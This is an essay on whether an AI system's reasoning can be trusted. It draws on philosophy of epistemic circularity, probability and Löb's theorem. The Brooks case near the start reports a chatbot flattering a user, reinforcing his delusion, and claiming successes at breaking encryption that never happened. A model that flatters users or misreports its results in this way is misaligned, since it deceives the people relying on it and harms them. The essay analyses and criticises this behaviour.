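# Testing whether an AI system reasons soundly before relying on its advice

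## What the question is, and why the system's own answer does not settle it

People take advice from AI systems on questions they cannot answer themselves, so they often cannot tell whether the advice is good. They can first try to find out whether the system reasons well, but this raises the problem of epistemic circularity, which means defending the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. The problem arises for any source of information, including a witness, an instrument or one's own memory. The philosopher William Alston gave it its modern name, but the sceptics of ancient Greece already knew of it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*.

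The question arises most plainly when a person about to act on an AI system's advice asks the system whether its reasoning deserves trust. Allan Brooks did this more than fifty times. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had used ChatGPT for a couple of years for everyday questions, including ones about weight loss and a dog that had eaten shepherd's pie (Michigan Public, 2026). In May 2025 he asked it about the number pi. Over the next three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments. By then, Fortune (2025) reported, he thought the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger.

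The New York Times analysed the transcript in an article that DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Eight hours in, Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". He wanted proof, so the chatbot wrote programs to attack the encryption, and when these made little progress it reported successes that had never happened. Towards the end he asked whether the whole thing could have been a hallucination, and ChatGPT replied, "The work is sound." Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, looked at the formulas and programs for the newspaper and found them unpersuasive. Brooks stopped believing in the work when he described it to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at close to zero.

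It was reasonable for Brooks to ask, because he had not finished high school and could not judge the mathematics himself, but he asked the wrong source.

### Two questions in one

"Can this system be rational before I trust it?" combines two questions: whether the system's reasoning respects evidence and logic, and whether anyone has good grounds to believe that it does before trusting the system.

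In principle, whether an AI system reasons soundly does not depend on whether anyone trusts it or has grounds to, just as a new thermometer is accurate or inaccurate before anyone checks it against another. With a chatbot, however, the text of the conversation is part of what the model works from. Brooks wrote to ChatGPT as a believer for weeks, and what he wrote helped to shape its replies. By the time a user trusts a chatbot, it may therefore not reason quite as it would have if he had tested it on the first day.

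The harder problem is getting evidence that a system reasons soundly. Anthropic concedes in Claude's constitution that it might create a version of its Claude model with trustworthy values and still impose restrictions it would regret if it could better verify those values. The passage concerns values more than reasoning, but a system's reasoning can also be sound without anyone being able to verify it. People may then rely on an unsound system and get bad advice, or reject a sound one and miss good advice. Anthropic also says that people usually decide how far to trust another's judgement through direct checks, a track record, or both, and it does not include the other party's own word.

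### What "rational" means

At least three different properties go by the name of rationality, and a test for one of them can miss the other two.

A system is coherent if its beliefs and choices fit together. An incoherent system might hold that rain tomorrow is more likely than not and also that a dry day is more likely than not, or it might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A tester can look for such faults without knowing anything about the weather, which makes coherence attractive to test. But coherent beliefs can still be false, so a test of coherence alone cannot show that they are accurate.

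A system is accurate if its conclusions are mostly true and the claims it makes with 80 percent confidence are true about 80 percent of the time. Measuring this requires correct answers from a source other than the system.

Responsiveness to reasons concerns why the system reaches its conclusions. Those conclusions should change when the evidence changes, and stay the same when the only change is in the user's mood, the phrasing of the question or how badly the user wants a particular answer. Neither accuracy nor responsiveness guarantees the other. A printed table of correct answers is accurate but does not respond to evidence, and a careful reasoner given false reports will reach wrong conclusions despite reasoning well.

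ChatGPT's replies to Brooks largely had the first property, since each instalment of the story fit the last. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who reviewed the transcript, compared chatbots to improvising actors who keep adding to a scene. The replies lacked accuracy altogether. In a small test of responsiveness, the reporters gave excerpts of the conversation to two other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked each for the next reply. Wherever the models came in, they continued much as ChatGPT had. Yet Gemini had dismissed the same discovery when Brooks described it in a first message. The mathematics was no better in the reporters' test, but this time Gemini had earlier conversation to continue. The test used fewer than twenty messages of context each time, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

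What an advice-seeker wants is sound reasoning: reasoning that respects evidence and logic well enough to lead reliably to true or well-supported conclusions. That is mainly accuracy and responsiveness together, with as much coherence as they require. (Logicians also call a formal system sound when it proves only true sentences, which is a narrower idea.)

### Roxanne's gauge and Raymond's knight

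Two stories from the philosophical literature show different ways a person can go wrong when trying to establish soundness.

Jonathan Vogel published the story of Roxanne in 2000. Her car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think it is reliable. *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) uses a version in which she cannot see into the tank, does not remember filling it, and has no other information about the fuel. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes that the tank is full. She compares this belief with the reading and notes that the reading was correct. The next day the gauge reads "¼", she believes that the tank is a quarter full, and she notes another correct reading. After ten days her log shows ten correct readings and no errors, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

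Her conclusion is true, and no single step looks obviously wrong. But she compared each reading only with itself, so a broken gauge would have produced the same ten ticks in her log. Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping. A user of an AI system does the same thing if she asks it ten hard questions, believes the ten answers and counts them as ten successes. Brooks came close to this when he asked for proof. He counted the attack on the encryption as a success, but his only source for that was the chatbot whose claims he was trying to test.

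Barnett puts Raymond on an island whose inhabitants are knights, knaves and fools, a setup adapted from the logician Raymond Smullyan's puzzles. A knight answers every yes-or-no question correctly, a knave answers every one incorrectly, and a fool answers at random. Raymond meets an islander and doesn't know which kind he is, so he simply asks, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him.

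This is self-verification, which Thomas Reid mocked in the eighteenth century. He thought it ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him. On the island, a knight says yes because it is true, and a knave says yes because the true answer is no and he always gives the wrong one. A fool says yes half the time. Raymond therefore can't use the reply to tell the knight he is looking for from the knave he most needs to avoid.

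Roxanne's method and Raymond's are not equally bad, though. Nothing the gauge could have shown would have put a cross in Roxanne's log. Raymond's islander might have turned out to be a fool who said no, and then Raymond would have learned something. So there may be a little information in a yes, and Barnett shows how to work out how much. (Whether circular support of this kind can ever justify a belief remains in dispute among philosophers, some of whom accept it as the price of avoiding general scepticism.)

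### Tests that cannot fail

A closer diagnosis of Roxanne's mistake comes from the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*. He argues that she is running a "no-lose investigation", an inquiry known in advance to be able to support a claim but unable to count against it. An inquiry is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for believing the claim.
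- She knows in advance that the inquiry will not leave her with justification for believing that the claim is false.
- She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the inquiry will leave her with justification for believing it.

Titelbaum gives the example of a king of England who has heard from an unreliable source that Giacomo, a visiting Italian jester, is a great seducer. To find out whether this is true, the king orders Giacomo to spend the evening telling the court about his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if he is a seducer and make up equally convincing ones if he is not. The penalty for disobedience is death, and Italian nobles at court know the truth and would gladly expose him. Giacomo spends the evening telling tales of broken hearts, all of which are true.

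The king has clearly learned nothing about the rumour, because he ordered the favourable evidence himself and would have heard it whether or not the rumour was true. Titelbaum adds a variation in which the king is called away and later asks an earl whether the jester told plenty of such stories. The king already knows that the earl will say yes, and even how he will say it. Any theory of justification is mistaken if it implies that hearing the earl's answer leaves the king better placed to judge the rumour.

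It matters that the definition concerns what the investigator knows in advance. Suppose somebody drills for oil where there is oil just below the surface. The drilling is in a sense bound to succeed, but the test is honest because the driller does not know that, and a dry hole would have counted against him. The king, by contrast, could not have named any event that evening that would have changed his mind. Titelbaum finds the same objection in Karl Popper's demand that a scientific theory be falsifiable, and earlier in Francis Bacon. He thinks this objection has deeper roots than the complaint about circularity.

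A person who knows that a chatbot reassures everyone who asks, and who means to take its reassurance as support, is in the king's position. To get out of it, she must at least find a test that can fail and be able to say beforehand which result would count as failure. Raymond's question can fail, but it is still a poor question, because the chance of failure also has to differ between good sources and bad ones. One can calculate how much it differs.

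### How much a "yes" is worth

In an invented example, 100 sound AI systems and 100 unsound ones look alike on the surface. When asked whether their reasoning is sound, 99 of the sound systems answer "I am sound", and so do 97 of the unsound ones. Nearly every system calls itself sound, whether or not it is.

| Answer | Sound systems | Unsound systems | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a system giving this answer is sound |
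|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am sound" | 99 | 97 | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| "I am not sound" | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 25% |

A user who draws one system at random starts out 50 percent confident that it is sound. If it answers yes, it is one of 196 systems that do, of which 99 are sound, so her confidence rises only to about 50.5 percent. If it answers no, it is one of only four that do, of which one is sound, so her confidence falls to 25 percent.

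The likelihood ratio is the number that drives these results. It is the probability of the answer from a sound system divided by the probability of the same answer from an unsound one. For a yes that is 0.99 divided by 0.97, or about 1.02, and for a no it is 0.01 divided by 0.03, or one third. The ratio tells the user what to do with whatever belief she held before, once she has put that belief in the form of odds:

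odds after the answer = odds before the answer × likelihood ratio

Even odds are 1 to 1, so a yes moves her to 1.02 to 1, which is again 50.5 percent. A more sceptical user who began at 10 percent would end at about 10.2 percent. The two disagree about the system but can agree that its answer is very weak evidence, because the ratio does not depend on where they started. It depends on how often unsound systems say yes (97 percent) as well as how often sound ones do (99 percent). Raising the first user from 50 to 95 percent would take a ratio of 19, which means that unsound systems could say yes only about 5 percent of the time.

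These figures also satisfy Titelbaum's requirement. The user has a 98 percent chance of hearing yes, which raises her belief by half a percentage point, and a 2 percent chance of hearing no, which lowers it by 25 points. Weighted by their chances, the two possible later beliefs average exactly the 50 percent she started with. For every test that a person evaluates consistently, her belief beforehand is the weighted average of the beliefs she might hold afterwards, so if no result could lower it, no result can raise it.

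Brooks asked repeatedly, and his fifty reassurances all came from one system in one long conversation. Toner's account of how chatbots build on what has gone before suggests that the later answers largely followed from the earlier ones, so they should count for less than independent answers would. Fifty independent yeses at a ratio of 1.02 would multiply to about 2.8, enough to raise a belief from 50 percent to roughly 73 percent. But if an unsound system that says yes once will say it every time, the later yeses add no evidence to the first.

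On Barnett's island, the effect of a yes depends on what kinds of unreliable source there might be. If there are only knights and fools, equally common, a yes raises the chance that the islander is a knight from one half to two thirds. If the same islander had said that another islander was a knight, the chance of that being true would have been higher, at three quarters. The difference arises because a fool can be wrong about himself only by claiming to be a knight, even if he isn't vain, whereas he can be wrong about other people in either direction.

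If we add the knaves, Raymond begins with a one-third chance for each kind. After a yes, the chances that he is talking to a knight and to a knave each rise to 40 percent, and the chance that he is talking to a fool falls to 20 percent. Raymond cares about whether the next answer will be correct, and the chance of that is still one half, as it was before he asked. The islander is now more likely to be a knight or a knave, but Raymond has no better reason to take his advice.

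The way AI systems are trained gives particular reasons to expect that unsound ones will often say they reason soundly. Human ratings of replies are used in training chatbots, and Toner points out that people tend to rate flattering replies well. A model can also learn answers about itself from training material meant to produce them. Anthropic reports that Claude uses the constitution to construct training data for future versions, including responses in line with the values in that document. The resulting self-descriptions may still be true, but a model can learn to say "my reasoning is sound" without learning to reason soundly. Anthropic allows that Claude's introspective reports may not reflect what is happening inside it, and the accuracy of such reports has to be measured.

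Developers can improve the ratio. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London simulated a user with delusions, and according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, a newer ChatGPT model and Claude held back, while Gemini and xAI's Grok encouraged the delusions. If training made unsound systems say "I am sound" only half the time and left sound ones at 99 percent, a yes would raise a 50 percent belief that a system is sound to about 66 percent. But training can also just teach every system to be modest, and a modest answer that every system gives is as uninformative as a confident one. Every conversation Brooks had with ChatGPT carried a true warning that it can make mistakes, which gave him no way to tell a sound conversation from an unsound one.

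Roxanne's gauge illustrates how large the ratio can get when the test is good. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings and she compares it with a dipstick every day. Barnett calculates that a gauge giving random readings would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million tries, while one that is right 99.9 percent of the time would do so with a probability of 99 percent. Ten matches with the dipstick therefore give a likelihood ratio of nearly ten million. If she checked the gauge against itself instead, ten matches would give a ratio of exactly one, though the log would look the same. The difference comes entirely from using the dipstick, provided that it is independent of the gauge. Titelbaum complains that philosophers have said very little about what "independent" has to mean here.

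## Whether a reasoner can vouch for itself

A driver can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, but she has to rely on her eyes to read it. If she doubts her eyes, she can ask a passenger to read it, but then she relies on her ears. Every check on a source of information ends at some source that the checker uses without checking it, and this is also true when a person tests an AI system. Some philosophers conclude that circular support is unavoidable for our most basic ways of forming beliefs, and that it does little harm there. If so, one might wonder why an AI system should not support its own reliability in the same way.

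### Supporting perception with perception

The classic defence of circular support is Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). Alston asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations where people normally use it. The simplest way is to compile a track record. If someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston looks, sees the goldfinch, and counts the belief as correct. After many cases, he might find that 97 percent of the beliefs were true.

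But he used his own eyes to count. A camera would not help, because somebody has to look at the photographs. Even if ecologists could predict the goldfinch without seeing it, as astronomers worked out the position of Neptune, their science would still rest on observations. The argument that people who trust their senses make successful predictions and agree with one another also depends on the senses, because they find out about the successes by looking and about the agreement by listening.

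Alston calls a source "basic" if any otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thinks it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it.

The premises of his track-record argument are about goldfinches and trees, so the argument is not circular in the ordinary way, with its conclusion among its premises. The circularity appears only when somebody asks why he accepts those premises, because he would eventually have to answer that his senses are reliable. He has been assuming this in practice, perhaps without ever putting it into words.

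Whether this ruins the argument depends on what justifies a person in believing a premise. Suppose she is justified in believing that a tree is in front of her as long as it looks that way and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. Then she does not need to establish first that her eyes are reliable. She can be justified in believing her premises before she has any justification for concluding that her eyes are reliable, and the track record can then justify that conclusion.

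A critic may insist that someone who sees a tree must first justify her trust in her eyes. Alston replies that this demand has no natural stopping point. If seeing the tree is not enough without a justified belief that seeing is reliable, then seeing plus that belief should not be enough either, without another justified belief that the combination is reliable. At some point a condition has to be enough just because it holds, and Alston asks why that should not be the original one.

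Alston admits that the argument cannot win over a person who really doubts her senses, because she will reject its premises. It can only reassure someone who already relies on her senses and wonders whether she has good reason to. Nor can anyone justify all her beliefs at once. She can justify any one of them, but only by relying on others that she has not yet justified.

### Examining a mind with that same mind

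Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human rationality, comes to a similar view in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He believes the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has. He believes the future will resemble the past because that assumption has worked so far, which is another appeal to the past.

More evidence does not remove the circularity, because what evidence supports depends on what one assumed beforehand. Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If the urn's maker picked the proportion of red at random, the chance that the next ball is red is 4 in 11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour, seven of the eleven left are red, so the chance is 7 in 11. One can even imagine a mind that expects whatever has happened often to stop happening, and so takes its rule's past failures as evidence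 that the rule will work next time.

Yudkowsky treats "Should I trust my brain?" as an ordinary question about how well the brain does, on which kinds of problem, and how it came to be the way it is. Natural selection would soon have eliminated creatures that systematically expected the opposite of what they had seen, so there is some reason to expect brains to work. But it shaped them for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, so there are also particular reasons to doubt them. He has to use his brain to examine itself, but he treats no assumption as off limits, and he thinks this separates his procedure from blind faith.

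He also explains why some circular arguments are worthless. Suppose a sheet of paper contains the claims that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing connects the paper to helium, so the figure could be right only by coincidence. A respectable circular argument includes an account of how the belief came to match the world, and parts of that account could turn out to be false.

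When a reasoner vouches for itself, most of the support comes from the account of how its reasoning was formed, not from the self-examination. A mind that expects patterns to stop can also examine itself, and it will pass by its own standards. Yudkowsky grants that most minds generated at random and left to reach agreement with themselves would be wrong, but answers that natural selection did not generate human minds at random. That is an empirical claim about people. For an AI system, the claim would have to be about what its training rewarded. Training that rewards correct answers gives some reason to expect sound reasoning, more than training that rewards answers people like. Somebody has to find out which kind of training the system had, and its own assessment of its reasoning doesn't help with that.

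### The crystal ball's track record

A believer in crystal balls can compile a perfect track record by checking the ball only against itself, as Roxanne did with her gauge. Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, uses this case against Alston. On Alston's account, the track-record argument for eyesight succeeds because eyesight is in fact reliable, while the one for the crystal ball fails because the ball is not. Yet the two arguments have the same form, and a person giving either one can't tell from the argument itself whether it succeeds.

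Bondy compares a reasoner who vouches for herself to someone with a heavy cold who sniffs the milk to check whether it has gone off. The milk would not smell sour to him even if it had, and her argument would look just as good to her even if its conclusion were false.

Alston himself later conceded that circular arguments will not separate reliable sources from unreliable ones, in work quoted by Lynch and Silva (2016) in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* Perception may be able to support itself if it is reliable, but this does not help a person who is wondering whether it is. Lynch and Silva also argue that giving another person a reason means offering her something she would recognise as a reason if she reasoned consistently from her own principles. A circular argument cannot do that when the two people are disputing whether the source is reliable.

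According to Bondy, the philosopher Michael Bergmann holds that circular support is harmful only when a person doubts the source or ought to doubt it. Bondy thinks this distinction makes no difference. For an AI system, the disagreement hardly matters, because anyone who asks whether the system reasons soundly has already raised the doubt. Even on Bergmann's more generous view, they cannot settle it by asking the system.

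### Trusting a doubtful source on anything at all

Barnett thinks the mistake happens earlier, before anyone reaches a conclusion about reliability. On his view, a person may believe what a source tells her only if she already has justification for thinking the source reliable. Without that justification, she may not believe the source about anything, including itself. He calls this view reductionism because it reduces the fault in circular arguments to the fault of believing a source without grounds to trust it.

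Barnett shows that it is hard to accept Roxanne's belief in each reading of her gauge while rejecting her conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Suppose that on the first day she is justified in believing that the tank is full. She can see that the gauge reads "full", so she should also believe that the reading is correct. The same holds on each of the following days, so by the tenth she should believe that the gauge has made no errors. But a gauge that gave random readings would almost never be right ten days running, so once she accepts the perfect record, she cannot reasonably stay neutral about whether the gauge is reliable. Barnett concludes that she should not have believed the readings in the first place.

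The argument becomes clearer with degrees of confidence. Take a source that answers yes-or-no questions and is either always right or merely guessing, with even chances of each. Barnett calculates its expected reliability by weighting the two possibilities:

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%

Suppose a person thinks a source of yes-or-no answers is equally likely to be perfect or guessing. If she has no prior view on a question and the source is not biased towards yes or no, she should be 75 percent confident in its answer. If she is instead 90 percent confident in each answer, she expects about 90 percent of the answers to be right over a long series of questions. A perfect source would get them all right and a guesser about half, so her expectation makes sense only if she is 80 percent sure that the source is perfect (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%). By believing each answer a little too firmly, she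 has raised her confidence in the source from 50 to 80 percent without checking a single answer.

A user who knows nothing about an AI system can still give its answers as much weight as its expected reliability warrants. To give them more, she needs evidence from outside the system.

### Knowledge too easy or impossible

If the same rule applied to a person's eyes and memory, she would need grounds for trusting them before she used them. Those grounds would have to come from another faculty, which would need grounds of its own, so she could never start. James Van Cleve argued in 2003, as Barnett reports, that we may have to accept bootstrapping as legitimate because the alternative is an implausible scepticism. If no source can give knowledge before anyone has checked it, then nobody knows anything, but if some sources can, then Roxanne can learn that her gauge is reliable by consulting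 the gauge.

A third option is to accept that unchecked sources give knowledge about fuel and trees, but deny that anyone can use that knowledge to learn that the sources are reliable. Melchior argues that this means giving up closure, the principle that a person who knows something is also in a position to know what she can see follows from it. Roxanne would know that the tank is full and that the gauge reads "full", but she would not be entitled to conclude that the gauge is correct.

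Stewart Cohen tried to escape the dilemma by reasoning from a supposition. A person supposes that a table looks red, infers within that supposition that it is red, and concludes, without looking at any table, that if a table looks red then it probably is red. She could then have grounds for trusting her eyes before she opened them. Van Cleve objects that a principle such as "if something looks red to you, you may believe that it is red" justifies a belief only for someone to whom something does look red, and that merely supposing so is not enough. He concludes that the problem remains.

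None of these options is satisfactory, but the dilemma is serious only for sources that people cannot do without. A driver can check her fuel gauge, so she doesn't have to choose between trusting it unchecked and knowing nothing about how much fuel she has.

### A licence for people and not for machines

Barnett suggests that people may rely on their own faculties without first having evidence that these are reliable, but need such evidence before they rely on an outside source. He only sketches this proposal. Thomas Reid would have rejected it, because he mocked self-verification, including the use of reason to defend reason.

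Whichever side of that dispute is right, an AI system is not a basic source, by Alston's definition, for the person consulting it. She can check its arithmetic with a calculator and its account of a document against the document itself. These checks depend on her own eyes and reasoning, which perhaps nobody can defend without arguing in a circle, but she relied on those before she had the AI system and will keep doing so whatever she decides about it. Yudkowsky remarks that if he trusted a computer program over his own brain, that would still be his own decision.

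If an AI system has beliefs at all, it too might conceivably be entitled to rely on its own reasoning without first proving it reliable, since it also has nothing else to start from. But that would not entitle the user to rely on the system's reasoning without proof, because to her the system is an outside source. Similarly, a witness's right to trust his own memory doesn't show a court that his testimony is reliable.

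A person testing an AI system can check its reasoning against her own, which the system can't do when it tests itself. That difference shrinks if she lets the system choose the test questions, mark the answers and explain what the marks mean. She is then using her own judgment only to read what the system has written, so the test relies on the same reasoning it is meant to check.

### Reliability without reflection

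Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models have reliabilist justification but lack reflective justification. A belief has reliabilist justification if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer knows nothing about that process. It has reflective justification if the believer also has access to the reasons for it and recognises that her way of reaching it is reliable. A student who accepts on authority that transfinite numbers exist has at most reliabilist justification, while one who has understood the proof has reflective justification as well.

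Hila argues that a language model has no access to the reasons its information is well founded. It cannot weigh evidence, and it gets its information about the world only from data that people have selected. It passes on conclusions people have already reasoned out, so it can be no better than its training data. As evidence, he cites the persistence of hallucinations, which are plausible statements that a model has made up.

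Some of this evidence does not support the claim. Hallucinations show that a model is sometimes unreliable, which counts against the reliabilist justification that Hila grants it. They reveal little about whether the model can reflect on its reasons, since people who understand their reasons well still make mistakes.

The claim about training data is also too strong, because the quality of human writing need not limit how well a model reasons. Hila himself describes reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal adjusts the model's behaviour. If a program tests whether the model's code runs correctly or its proof is valid, the reward depends on the code or proof itself, even if the text the model first learned from contained mistakes.

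Hila's central claim, that models lack access to their own reasons, is harder to judge. He argues that reflection would require a model to represent to itself how it learns, and that nobody has yet found a mathematical account of this ability. He reports no experiment, but a tester could look for indirect evidence. Suppose a model recommends one loan over another and gives the lower interest rate as its reason. The tester swaps the two rates and asks again. If the model still recommends the same loan, the rate probably didn't decide its choice, which supports Hila's claim. If the recommendation changes, the model has responded to the reason it gave, but it may still lack the awareness of its own reliability that reflective justification requires.

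But people have that awareness only in a limited way. They judge their own reliability with the same faculties they are judging, and Alston argued that nobody can fully establish their own reliability. Hila accepts that human justification is fallible and incomplete, so he cannot fault a machine merely for failing to justify everything it relies on. He has to show that it lacks the partial reflection that people manage, which he has not yet done.

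Someone seeking advice can leave this question open, because a model with no reflective justification could still be an excellent adviser, just as a reliable gauge is a good guide to the fuel in a tank. She needs evidence that the process is reliable, and Hila agrees with Barnett on this point. He holds that people who do not work through the reasons for a claim themselves have a duty to evaluate the reliability of its source.

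### Löb's theorem

Philosophers disagree about what counts as justification, but one version of the question of whether a reasoner can vouch for itself has an exact answer in mathematical logic. In that version, the question is whether a proof system can prove that it is sound, in the formal sense that everything it proves is true.

Let T be a system with fixed axioms and rules of proof, strong enough for elementary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences and proofs as numbers. This turns "T proves P" into a statement about numbers, which T can prove things about. Logicians write this statement as □P, so □P → P means "if T proves P, then P is true".

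If T could prove □P → P for every sentence P, it would have vouched for itself completely. In 1955 Martin Löb proved that it can do so only where this is of no use:

**If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.**

Löb's proof adapts an old paradox about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then what it states holds, and since we are also supposing that it is true, Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what the sentence states, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof uses the same steps but replaces "this sentence is true" with "T proves this sentence", which gives a theorem instead of a paradox.

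It needs three facts about T:

- **Recording.** If T proves a sentence P, then T also proves □P. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, and T is strong enough to carry it out.
- **Chaining.** T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). In words, if T proves "if P then Q" and also proves P, then it proves Q.
- **Inner recording.** T proves □P → □□P. This is the recording fact again, but now as something that T itself can prove.

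The proof also needs a sentence that refers to its own provability. Gödel's method gives, for any P, a sentence L such that T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. L therefore means "if T proves this sentence, then P".

Now assume that T proves □P → P. The proof runs as follows.

1. T proves L → (□L → P). This is half of the equivalence that Gödel's method supplies.
2. T proves □(L → (□L → P)), by recording.
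3. T proves □L → □(□L → P), by chaining.
4. T proves □L → (□□L → □P), by chaining once more.
5. T proves □L → □□L, by inner recording.
6. T proves □L → □P. Line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 asks for.
7. T proves □L → P, because by assumption it proves □P → P.
8. T proves L, because L is equivalent to the sentence it has just proved.
9. T proves □L, by recording.
10. T proves P, from lines 7 and 9.

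The assumption comes in only at line 7. Everything before that holds for any P whatever, true or false.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if it can also prove the conjecture itself. The same holds for any other sentence in the language of arithmetic.

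If T proved □P → P for every sentence P, it would prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem it would then prove 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. Arithmetic cannot express this claim in one sentence, because it cannot define its own notion of truth, so logicians use the infinite list of sentences □P → P instead. Since T proves that 0 and 1 are different, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency is therefore a special case of Löb's theorem.

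An inconsistent system, by contrast, proves every sentence, including every item on the list. So among systems of this kind, only unsound ones can fully prove their own soundness. Lacking such a proof doesn't count against a system, since every sound system lacks one too.

### Stronger systems and trusted successors

A stronger system can prove that T is sound, which T itself cannot do. Set theory, for instance, can define truth for statements of arithmetic. Mathematicians can use this definition to show that each axiom of Peano arithmetic is true and that each rule leads from truths only to truths, so everything Peano arithmetic proves is true. A simpler method is to add all the sentences □P → P to T as new axioms, with □ still meaning "T proves". The enlarged system proves each statement on T's list in one step. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because these sentences are about T's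 proofs and not about those of the enlarged system.

But the enlarged system has a list of its own, and Löb's theorem applies to that too. Proving that list requires a third system, and proving the third system's list requires a fourth. Each system assumes more than the one before, so a person who doubts T has at least as much reason to doubt the system used to justify it. Such a person is much like Alston's sceptic, who rejects the premises. Mathematicians who trust set theory do so partly because generations of them have used it without finding a contradiction, though this doesn't prove that it has none.

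Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found that the same obstacle arises for machines that build other machines. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) considers an agent that acts only when it has proved, in some system T, that the action will serve its goal. The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check every action the successor will take, so it has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only on what it has proved in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore serve the goal. Löb's theorem blocks the middle step.

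The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system, but that successor could in turn approve only a weaker one still. Over generations, the machines would reason in ever weaker systems, even though nothing was wrong with the first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe technical constructions that avoid this, including an endless descending series of systems in which each can prove what it needs about the next. They regard the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. Their work shows that even an agent that has no doubts about T and fully intends to keep using it cannot prove that a machine just like itself deserves the same confidence.

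### Trust that comes in degrees

The situation changes when a reasoner can hold beliefs with probabilities instead of relying only on proof, which is all or nothing. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats each statement's current probability as its price in a market, where traders bet against the prices. A logical inductor is a procedure that sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The paper shows that a computer program could do this, though the program it presents is far too slow for practical use.

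"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proves that a logical inductor, a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time, comes to trust its future self. If it assumes today that on a given later day it will assign a statement a probability above 90 percent, then its probability for the statement today, on that assumption, will be roughly 90 percent or more, with an error that shrinks towards zero as time goes on. The theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold because an exact one would cause trouble with statements such as "the probability of this statement will be below 90 percent". The reasoner also becomes ever more confident that its axioms lead to no contradiction in proofs up to any given computable length, even when it has not had time to examine them all.

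None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, because the reasoner assigns a high probability to its future opinions being well founded but does not prove that they are. This shows that a reasoner can have well-behaved confidence in itself, which the results about proof had cast doubt on. But the advice-seeker can use this only if she knows the reasoner is a logical inductor, and she would learn that from a mathematical proof about the program, not from the program's confidence. There is no such proof for a language model that expresses trust in its own future answers.

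Löb's theorem also leaves room for statistical evidence that a system is reliable, even if the system deals in proofs. Suppose T has produced a thousand theorems, each stating whether a particular number is prime, and somebody checks each one by trying the possible divisors. If all thousand are right, she has good reason to expect the next theorem of this kind to be right too. She has not proved □P → P for every P, and Löb's ten steps don't apply to her conclusion, which is about how often T is right about primes. That conclusion could be wrong, and a single wrong theorem among the thousand would have counted against it.

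## The view that a track record is enough

On one view, a track record is all anyone needs to judge whether to rely on an AI system, and it doesn't matter whether a reasoner can establish its own reliability. For example, someone can check a thousand of a proof system's theorems about primes by trying the divisors, and count how often the system was right, without considering what it outputs about its own reliability.

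The best argument for this view comes from Roxanne's dipstick, which turned a worthless log into strong evidence. The equivalent for an AI system is ground truth, meaning correct answers to test questions, established without using the system under test. A tester with this answer key can judge the system by its answers without examining how it works, as most people do with a thermometer.

Such a test can fail, as Titelbaum requires, and even a short one is worth far more than the system's word. Suppose sound systems get 90 percent of a certain kind of question right and unsound ones get 60 percent. If a system answers 18 out of 20 correctly, the likelihood ratio is

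(0.9 / 0.6)¹⁸ × (0.1 / 0.4)² ≈ 92

A user who was 10 percent confident that the system was sound should now be about 91 percent confident. Her confidence would hardly have changed if the system had merely claimed to be sound.

### Sealed questions and future events

A tester can write questions whose answers she already knows and keep them secret until the test. She can mark the system's answers immediately, and she can choose questions similar to the ones she wants advice on. A lawyer, for instance, could use contract disputes that a court has already decided.

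A high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text may include the test's questions and answers. Keeping the questions secret is also hard, because a tester who enters them into a model on a company's servers gives the company a copy.

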